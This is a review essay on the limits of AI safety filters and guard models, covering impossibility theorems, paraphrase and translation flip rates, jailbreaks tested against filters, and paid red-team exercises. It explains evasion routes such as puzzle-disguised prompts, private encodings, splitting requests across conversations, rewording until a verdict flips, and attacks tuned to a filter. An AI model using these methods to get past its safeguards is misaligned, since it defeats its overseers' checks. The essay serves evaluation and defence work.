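Some actions break no rule when they happen but make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The paper describes a *shield* placed between the learner and its environment. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The other checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if unsafe, so this version is a constraint layer.

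One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never fill up or run dry. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres does not immediately break a rule, but 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again, and none might flow out, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres.

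To find such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves. They compute $W$, the set of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. If $\delta(g, \ell, a)$ is the state that follows when the system is in state $g$, observes $\ell$ and takes action $a$, the shield allows

$$\{a : \delta(g, \ell, a) \in W\}$$

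For the tank, the game has 602 states. The researchers prove that a shield built this way never permits a violation and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the known facts.

Neither proof depends on how the learner picks its actions, so the guarantee would be the same for a language model as for a random number generator. Both proofs do assume that the description of the environment is correct. If a faulty inlet delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

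Current tools make shields easier to build, but they still require a description of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates this description automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. The software can do this because a program already defines every rule of the grid world. No comparable description exists of what people will do after they read advice.

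### Which forbidden classes allow an exact check

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that a model that can produce every finite string of text has an exact guard if and only if the forbidden class is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always determine correctly whether a given string belongs to it.

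If a program can decide which strings belong to the forbidden class, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives us such a program. To find out whether a string is forbidden, we run the model on one prompt and random seed after another until it produces that string, then check the guard's verdict. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. An undecidable class therefore has no exact guard.

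Many classes defined by a program's behaviour are undecidable. For example, a program might run a long harmless calculation and wipe a disk only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish. When the forbidden outputs form an undecidable class, any guard that blocks all of them also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

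Harm that is hard to detect in an output may be easy to stop later. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will wipe a disk, but a monitor that checks each command as the program runs can block the one that would. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if the operator has specified the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. Hard dose limits on hospital infusion pumps work this way, except when staff use the mode that skips them. When the output is advice to a person, the operator has no such later chance, because no monitor checks the tablets before the patient takes them.

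The theorem matters less in practice than "no perfect guardrail" might suggest. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and an exact guard exists in principle as a list of the forbidden ones. Nobody could write that list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

The theorem also puts no lower limit on the average error rate, since a guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user ever receives. A low average is less reassuring when an attacker picks the prompts, and Amer and colleagues express this as a bound. If a share $\alpha$ of uses are attacks, a share $\sigma$ of attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one attack in 10,000 uses and a 5% success rate, that means five successful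 attacks per million uses, even if the guard is almost never wrong about ordinary traffic.

### Filters that are much faster than the model

An exact filter may exist and still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether there is always a filter that is both accurate and fast. Their first theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. It has five premises:

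1. The guarded model is powerful, and some prompts lead it to produce harmful answers.
2. The filter's designers may send queries to the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model.
4. The filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through, and innocent prompts are highly varied. Without this premise, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.
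5. *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are problems that need a fixed amount of sequential computation, so extra computers working in parallel don't help. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist but haven't proved it.

From these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model, and a method of generating harmful prompts for it, such that the filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. So a filter that flags 0.1% of innocent prompts will flag only about 0.1% of these harmful ones. Two companion theorems extend the result to much slower filters, but assume a model that cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key.

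The third premise is stronger than it looks. Formally, the model takes about $t$ steps per token, and the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a trillion, the limit would be around a million steps, and a guard model a tenth the size of the guarded model would far exceed it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, argues that this gap in computation is realistic because Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading chat models. That comparison shows that guard models are smaller, but not that they are small enough for the theorem to apply.

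An operator could avoid the third premise by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that the operator might then just use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These objections are reasonable, but they are practical rather than mathematical. A company that has already built a capable model may well prefer to pay for a second one to check it rather than start again.

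Another, simpler way around the first theorem is to check the answer. The model in the proof gives nearly the same harmful answer to a disguised request as to the plain one, so an output check would examine the harmful text directly. The theorem is a serious problem for systems that filter only prompts, and a good reason to check outputs as well.

### When no one can look up what counts as harmful

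Ball and colleagues address output checks in Theorem 4, which is Theorem 2 in the conference version. The filter now reads both the prompt and the answer, and may run for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes time-lock puzzles, and it adds the assumption of a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can query. This standard assigns a number to every output, with 0 for harmless and higher numbers for greater harm. The filter may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs, or from an approximate description of the standard, but it can't look up the correct number for a new output.

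The conclusion is that for every model $M$ there are a standard of harm $\mathcal{H}'$ and another model $M'$, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by that standard but cannot be distinguished from those of $M$ by any efficient filter. The proof again uses a puzzle, but this one takes the filter too long to solve. Only the standard of harm has no time limit. Ball and colleagues interpret it as the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually become clear. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain kinds of client.

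That business-plan example is realistic, but the proof uses a model and a standard of harm that are constructed to fit each other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this explicit by restating the theorem as a way to turn an ordinary model and its measure of harm into a malicious pair. The theorem therefore shows that some standards of harm defeat every efficient output filter, but it doesn't establish whether "instructions for making a nerve agent" or "encouragement to self-harm" is one of them.

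Ball and colleagues also write that output filters are "trivial to construct" if it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. The dose check, for example, judges harm by comparing two numbers. The filter can do this itself, so the theorem's premise that the standard of harm is inaccessible is false in this case. Most kinds of output that AI companies want to block are harder to judge than a dose, but the theorem doesn't cover them either. People can usually recognise a message that encourages suicide, for instance, but nobody can write down a formula for it. No theorem shows that a filter for such messages can succeed or that it must fail, so this has to be tested by experiment.

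### Filters that rewrite the prompt

A filter might reword a suspicious prompt, instead of rejecting it, to try to remove whatever makes it dangerous. In Theorem 5 of their 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues prove a limit on this approach using *watermarks*, statistical patterns that a model leaves in its choice of words so that its developer can later identify the text. They show that if a watermark can survive every edit of a certain kind, harmful instructions can too, so a fast filter that makes only such edits can't always make prompts safe.

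The theorem therefore applies only to filters whose changes the watermark can survive. No known watermark survives unlimited rewriting. A filter that replaces every prompt with a fixed text removes any hidden instruction, but it also removes the user's question. The theorem concerns the filters an operator would want, which make small changes and keep the meaning.

### Does a model built for a proof count?

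One objection to these theorems is that nobody would deploy the models in them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their first theorem "may exhibit contrived behavior", but answer with a precedent from cryptography. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The precedent shows that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, but not how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of those that never mattered.

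Ball and colleagues give a better answer in the conference version. They point out that an outsider who imposes a filter without access to the model's internals needs one that works for all models, and a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. This is a strong argument against, for example, a regulator who certifies one external filter as sufficient for any model. It is weaker against a developer who trained the guarded model and needs a filter only for that one. Every filter would fail for that developer only if the developer's model behaved like the model in the proof.

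Ordinary instruction-following models show the behaviour that the proof needs, to some extent. In tests by Ball and colleagues, attack prompts loosely based on their theory got past two open guard models more often than plain attack prompts did, with one exception. The method also worked on a commercial model in two examples. But the guard models were small, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their failures may come from limited training. A better guard model might catch the same prompts, whereas the theorem is about prompts that no fast filter could catch.

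Press coverage has overstated these results. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorems establish only that some models defeat all fast filters, and the dose check is a filter-based system with no hole of this kind. The article also quotes Gluch on the question the team began with, whether people can align a language model externally without understanding how it works inside. He answers no, which is fair if he means that no external method is sure to work for every model.

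### Filters that read the model's internals

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Their theorems don't establish how well a filter with access to the weights could perform.

The central step in the proofs doesn't apply to a probe. The first theorem holds because the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. The model does have time, and once it has solved the puzzle and started to act on the disguised request, its computation must contain that request in some form. A probe that runs at that point can use the model's solution, which it could not have computed itself. The output theorem has a similar gap, because the constructed model has the harmful content before hiding it in an innocent-looking answer.

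None of this guarantees that a probe would find the content. A weighted sum of activations may be too simple to pick it out, and anyone who designed a model to defeat filters could also make its internals hard to read. In the business-plan example, the model may have no representation of the harm for a probe to detect, because the discrimination only becomes apparent when the firm carries out the plan.

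Probes that read a model's internals can't exactly detect an undecidable class either. The proof by Amer and colleagues extends to probes with one small change. The prompt and random seed determine the activations, so a program that has found a prompt and seed that produce a given string can recompute the activations and check the probe's output. An exact probe would therefore decide an undecidable class, which is impossible. Amer and colleagues accept probes as evidence about particular systems but not as a general guarantee.

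In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) considers both external filters and filters with access to the model's internals. The model has had safety training that makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible. Dutt argues that a filter with limited computing power may then let some harmful outputs through. This conclusion is much weaker than an impossibility theorem. In the paper's experiments, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more compute, but it levelled off above zero. This plateau may reflect the particular filters tested rather than a limit that applies to all filters.

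### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A layer can judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a user can request several permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each function may have legitimate uses, so a filter that checks only one function has no basis for blocking it.

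The dose check has the same weakness if it keeps no record. Five recommendations of 1,000 mg each pass the single-dose limit, but together they exceed the daily maximum by 1,000 mg. Recording $a$ solves the problem because $d_{\max}$ is zero after four doses. This works because all the doses go on one patient's record and their combined effect is a sum. Nobody has a comparable rule for adding up what a person has learned from a series of texts, and if a user splits requests between two accounts, neither account's record is complete.

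How much the argument matters depends on the user, who has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the user might learn this from the model too, but a filter can look for requests for the overall plan. The argument is therefore most worrying when the user has some expertise. It is less worrying for the novices who concern Sharma and colleagues, since a novice may find the assembly harder than any single part.

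Blocking the parts would also block many legitimate users. If one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain encryption function wants to write ransomware, a layer that blocked the function would refuse 9,999 legitimate requests for every malicious one. The criminal could probably still find the function in a textbook.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about single answers. It assumes that the user and the model may share a private code unknown to the filter, and that the model can apply any such code without mistakes. Any permitted text might then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that has to block forbidden content in every possible disguise must block either everything or nothing. Unlike the results about undecidable classes, this theorem holds for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues find that an exact guard exists for such outputs, and they explain that the two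 results are consistent because their own forbidden class is a fixed set of strings, whereas the one in the theorem depends on what the reader can decode.

The theorem is less alarming because it allows arbitrary codes. If a code book pairs a weather report with a dangerous recipe, the person holding the book already has the recipe. A short general-purpose code would be more useful to an attacker, but its output tends to look scrambled, and a filter can refuse text it can't decode. Later work by Ball and colleagues shows that this defence can also fail in principle, because no efficient filter can distinguish their constructed model's answers from ordinary ones.

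Glukhov and colleagues recommend that companies treat filtering as a computer security problem, and use access controls and user monitoring to limit a risk they can't eliminate. They also describe a stricter option, in which the model can return only answers approved in advance. For example, a health service could have pharmacists write 200 leaflets and let the model choose among them. The model could still choose the wrong leaflet, but it couldn't invent a dose. Anyone whose question wasn't covered would have to ask a person.

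## Controlled tests: rewording and known attack prompts

In a controlled test, researchers run several guard models on the same texts, chosen in advance. Some researchers reword a text without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes. Others replay public jailbreaks. No one has proved whether a filter for, say, encouragement to self-harm can work, but these tests are an easy way to find out how well current guard models do.

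### Two refusals with different verdicts

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) illustrates a label flip with two harmless refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but it gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score, though a single pair can't establish that.

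This error does the user little harm, because a layer that blocks a refusal only replaces it with another refusal. But a guard model that reacts to wording could also pass a harmful answer because of how it is phrased.

To measure how often verdicts flip, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, answered the prompts and then reworded each answer several times. The same model discarded any paraphrases it judged to differ in meaning from the originals. Six guard models then scored the originals and the remaining paraphrases.

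The *label-flip rate* is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. The researchers report it separately for answers that the guard model first scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 to 1):

| Guard model | Parameters | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
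| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are expected, since a small change to a score of 0.48 can flip the label. Flips in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying. Between 36% and 75% of the answers in that band had at least one paraphrase that the guard model classified as safe. In the confidently safe band, the flip rate was under 1% for every guard model.

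The flip rate depends on the number of paraphrases because it counts any answer with at least one flip. If each paraphrase independently had a 6.7% chance of flipping the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would have a 50% chance of at least one flip. A 50% flip rate is therefore closer to the chance of success for someone who can try many wordings than to the chance that a single reworded harmful answer gets through.

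### How far to trust the flip rates

Pinneri and Louizos give no counts for the three bands, but the percentages suggest that very few answers were in the unsafe one. Five out of 14 gives 35.71%, and 17 out of 32 gives 53.12%, though larger counts in the same ratios would also fit. If 5 out of 14 is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, and the ranking of the guard models in that column means very little.

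The safe band must have been far larger, because a flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 answers. The two bands may therefore have had similar numbers of flips despite their very different flip rates. For example, 50% of 20 answers and 0.5% of 2,000 answers are both 10 answers.

Some of the low scores were probably wrong. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, and when a guard model scores nearly every answer as safe, a few of the exceptions will be false alarms that a paraphrase happens to correct. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Unless the prompt gave the first sentence a hostile meaning, the score of 0.21 was wrong.

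The screening for equal meaning was also fairly loose. When the researchers tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its highest-confidence verdicts raised this to 92%, but the judge then found fewer than 7% of the pairs it should have accepted. The figure for the actual paraphrases was probably better than 64%, because the language model wrote them to match, while only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. Still, one bad paraphrase is enough to count as a flip. In one published example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. The guard model rated the second as worse, and many readers would too.

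A set of handwritten refusals avoids this problem, because people checked that each one declined to answer. Llama Guard's average score was above 0.95 for every refusal, but there were extreme cases on individual prompts. "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" averaged 0.96, but for at least one prompt its score differed by 0.98 from that of the standard refusal. Llama Guard's score therefore does depend on wording, though less often than the unsafe column suggests.

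The confidence bands can also mislead. One way to make a guard model less overconfident is to divide all its logits by a constant, which moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes. When the researchers did this to the larger ShieldGemma, its flip rate in the ambiguous band still fell from 50% to 3%, because many stable answers moved into that band from the confident ones. Splitting the answers at 0.5 instead avoids this problem. With that split, 59% to 80% of the answers first scored unsafe had a paraphrase that flipped the verdict, compared with 0.5% to 4.3% of those first scored safe, so the imbalance remains.

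### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also propose a repair that needs no human labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases, they choose one target score $\hat{p}$ and train the guard model to bring every paraphrase's score $p_i$ towards it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The obvious target, the mean of the scores, often produced the fewest flips, but it did so by pushing scores upwards until some guard models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. A guard model that rates everything as safe never flips. Accuracy also fell on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

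The researchers therefore chose a more cautious target. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean is 0.50, right on the boundary. Because the scores trail off towards the high end, their method sets the target at the 25th percentile, 0.25, and training pulls the two high scores down towards the rest. The target is the 40th percentile if the scores are roughly symmetric, but the 75th if they trail off towards the low end. So when the guard model wrongly scores most wordings of a harmful answer as safe and gives only one or two a low score, training raises the low scores, which were correct.

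Average flip rates fell after training for all six guard models, including from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian. Granite Guardian's improvement may be larger, because its flip rates for the three bands after training average 5.3%, not the reported 9.1%. These averages also give the tiny unsafe band the same weight as the huge safe one. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average. ShieldGemma's accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%, so its verdicts are still wrong about half the time and making them more consistent has little value.

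Two of the claimed benefits hold only in part. The first is better *calibration*, meaning that the guard models' scores matched their actual accuracy more closely. In the detailed results, calibration error fell by up to 35% for the smaller Llama Guard but rose for both Granite Guardians.

The second is that the gains carry over to new kinds of rewording. The researchers tested this with four styles that they had kept out of the training data: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips in the confidently unsafe band did fall for all six guard models, from 42% to 18% for the larger ShieldGemma, for instance. Among safe answers the results were mixed:

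| Guard model | Familiar paraphrases, before training | After | Unseen styles, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 1.3% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.5% | 2.3% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 1.1% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
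| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 0.8% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The columns for familiar paraphrases include every answer that first scored 0.5 or above, while the columns for unseen styles include only the confidently safe answers. Flips increased for five of the six guard models on familiar paraphrases and for three on unseen styles.

The total number of flips may have risen, because far more answers were scored safe than unsafe. If 2,000 answers were scored safe, the rise in the larger Llama Guard's flip rate on them from 0.54% to 1.59% would add 21 flips. The original model scored about that many answers unsafe in total, if its 59.09% flip rate on unsafe answers means 13 out of 22.

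An operator mainly worried about harmful answers that get through when reworded might accept this tradeoff. A legal-advice service would have more reason to object, because its answers are normally written in legalese.

### Translation as a form of rewording

Translation is a severe form of rewording test because it changes every word of an answer but is supposed to keep the meaning. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. About one answer in six was harmful. The model missed 4.6% of the harmful answers in English (around 13) and 22.2% in Hindi (around 63). Across all 17 languages, it wrongly blocked 1,482 answers and missed 360 harmful ones. Its developers had used failures on this benchmark to generate extra training data, so it would probably do worse on new conversations.

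*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also finds that every family of guard models scores highest in English, and calls English results a "deceptive ceiling". But English has no consistent advantage over other widely spoken languages in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which compares F1 scores in ten languages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, on its loose setting, scored 89.4% in English, 91.1% in Arabic and 82.7% in Chinese, while Llama Guard 3 did worse in English than in any of the other nine. Guard models seem to struggle with languages that have little training data. *CREST* (2025) tries to address this by grouping 100 languages into clusters and training a guard model on 13 of the languages, in the hope that related ones benefit.

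The guarded models themselves have improved more. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, giving them the same harmful prompts in ten languages. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within about one percentage point of the rate in languages such as English and Chinese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests 61 model configurations with the same prompts and finds that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A small guard model placed around a leading model may therefore be the weaker of the two in Swahili.

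Smaller guarded models still seem to be less safe in languages other than English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. However, the smallest Llama Guard model labelled the answers, and if it is less reliable outside English, some of those 35 may have been harmless.

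### Known jailbreaks against the whole system

Most jailbreak studies test models without filters, although deployed systems usually have them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published attacks on seven models with filters, though not every attack on every model. The tests started from 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Five of the six filters checked both the prompt and the answer, and the sixth, GradSafe, checked only the prompt.

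The two attacks that worked best on GPT-4o succeeded 76% and 71% of the time without a filter. With Llama Guard as the filter, 3% and 13% of the attempts got past both checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 1% and 2% did. No attack on any of the seven models got past o3 more than 9% of the time. These results are the basis for the paper's main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every known jailbreak.

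For the second attack, Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the prompts but 85% of GPT-4o's answers to them, which illustrates why checking the answer is worthwhile.

The pass rates overstate how much harm would reach a user, because they include attempts that the model refused. One attack never got a harmful answer out of Qwen2.5-7B, yet 27% of its attempts count as passing OpenAI's moderation filter, which was right to let refusals through. A few of the published figures also contradict each other. In one case, a filter is listed as catching 97% of the answers but letting 86% of the attempts pass, which is impossible if an attempt has to get past both checks. The main finding doesn't depend on those entries.

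To measure wrongful blocks, Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on the original prompts, with no jailbreak applied:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

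PromptGuard caught almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its flags don't help tell the two apart. The claim that some filter catches each attack depends mainly on o3. An operator relying on o3 would have to accept its wrongful blocks, a seven-second wait and a cost of about one cent per exchange, or $9,600 per million exchanges. Llama Guard is much faster and was nearly as good on plain prompts, but it missed up to 48% of the attempts in some attacks, counting those that the protected model refused.

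The rates of wrongful blocks would be lower in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues wrote the harmless prompts to resemble the harmful ones. The filters wrongly blocked, for example, a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Some of the labels are also debatable. The "harmless" set includes two requests that many operators would want to block, one for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely and one for a Twitter thread on the most common ways people die by suicide.

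### Does judging the answer reduce wrongful blocks?

If a model refuses a harmful request or replies with a warning, its answer is safe and doesn't need blocking. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that layers that judge the prompt cause many wrongful blocks by ignoring this. Their own layer, OutGuard, is a set of probes for models that accept images as well as text. The probes run while the model generates an answer, and their training labels depend on whether that answer was harmful. OutGuard wrongly blocked 7.5% of LLaVA's safe answers and missed 5.5% of its harmful ones. For Qwen 3.5, it wrongly blocked 6.3% of safe answers and missed 1.2% of harmful ones.

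Those results could come from a better design or from better labels. Li and Zhan therefore retrained an existing detector, LoD, on the same data and answer-based labels as OutGuard. LoD's wrongful blocks fell from 62.5% to 11.2% on LLaVA and from 63.9% to 13.0% on Qwen. Its misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5% on LLaVA but hardly changed on Qwen.

This drop is less useful than it looks. In the dataset that supplied the training and test examples, 847 of the 1,347 safe answers, or 63%, were refusals or warnings in reply to harmful prompts. A perfect detector of harmful prompts would block all of these and none of the others, so its measured rate of wrongful blocks would be 63%. The original detector's rate was almost exactly the same, so it may have blocked hardly any harmless questions. Users mostly lost the model's own wording of a refusal, and sometimes a helpful warning.

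Harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to buy a can of coke, are a better test of how a layer affects ordinary users. OutGuard blocked 58% of these on LLaVA and 63% on Qwen. The retrained version of LoD blocked 71% and 100%. ProGuard, a layer that reads the finished answer, blocked 78% on both. OutGuard blocked the fewest, but a layer that blocks most such questions would still be very annoying to use. OutGuard also blocked 21% and 26% of safe answers on datasets unlike its training data.

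These figures suggest that seeing the answer isn't enough if the classifier still reacts to an alarming word. But they come from small probes trained on about 2,000 examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that refusals on live traffic fell by about half when Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, so a classifier with much more training can make good use of the answer.

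### Attacks that take the filter into account

A fixed set of prompts cannot show how well a layer works against an attacker who adapts to it, so developers also pay people to attack their systems. In their main test, Xin and colleagues used attacks that were not tailored to the filters. A fixed set also cannot show how well a layer works when ordinary users of a live product rephrase a question without thinking about the filter.

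The same researchers ran a small experiment to see how much this mattered. They used an automated attack that revises its prompt over several rounds, with Mistral-7B as the target and OpenAI's moderation filter as the constraint layer. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time without the filter and 28.4% with it. When they changed the attack to count an attempt as successful only if the answer also got past the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%.

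The filter stopped 71% of the otherwise successful attacks when they were not designed to get past it, but only about 10% when they were. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4, but a program can easily run an extra round or two unless the service limits attempts or bans repeat offenders. The experiment covered one attack, one target and one of the weaker filters. A filter that catches more than 77% of plain harmful prompts might perform better.

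Public test sets also become less useful as they become familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 prompts written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy overall, but scored 91% on the public prompts and 34% on the new ones. Some of the public prompts may have been in its training data, or the new prompts may have been harder. Testing the model with seven changes to the template around the prompts did not reveal this weakness, because its accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%.

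## Red-team exercises against classifier layers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers in several exercises and has published the counts, so readers can check how much the results prove.

### How an exercise is scored

Each participant gets access to the guarded model and a list of forbidden questions, and has to find one strategy that produces detailed answers to all of them. In the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

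A language model graded each participant's answers against a rubric, which listed the key facts a useful answer would contain. The researchers generated the rubric from the answers that a model without safety training gave to the same questions. The grader counted how many of the listed facts appeared in a participant's answer, and the answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For example, if the model typically covered 12 facts, an answer with six would pass.

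A pass therefore means the layer let through much of what the model would otherwise have written, not that the instructions would work in a laboratory. If the unguarded model makes a mistake, an answer that repeats it may earn credit under the rubric.

Sharma and colleagues look for a single strategy that gets every question answered, and they explain why by modeling a weapons project as a chain of steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If partial help were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. That is surely too low for a real attacker, who can retry a question or look up a missing step in a textbook.

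The programmer Simon Willison objected in February 2025 that even a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions reveals a worrying gap. His objection applies most strongly to attackers with some expertise, who may need only one or two answers.

### The prototype and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's title gives the figure only as "thousands of hours".

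Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six to that standard. At the unguarded model's full level of detail, the best report answered five.

Even some of these successes were doubtful, because the strongest reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants either turned the question into a more innocent one or drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough items from the rubric. This makes the layer look weaker than it was. But participants qualified for payment once an answer reached half detail, so they had little reason to improve it, and the full-detail results may overstate the layer's strength.

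The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The two classifiers together stopped far more of these prompts than the model's own training did. But the participants wrote the prompts to get past a safety-trained model, so the sample was bound to make the training look weak.

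The prototype tested in this exercise refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later system cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and refused far fewer requests, but it covered only chemical weapons. The study tested this later system only on generated prompts, including 5,681 built from techniques that the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The study therefore did not show that one system could both withstand paid attackers and refuse few ordinary requests.

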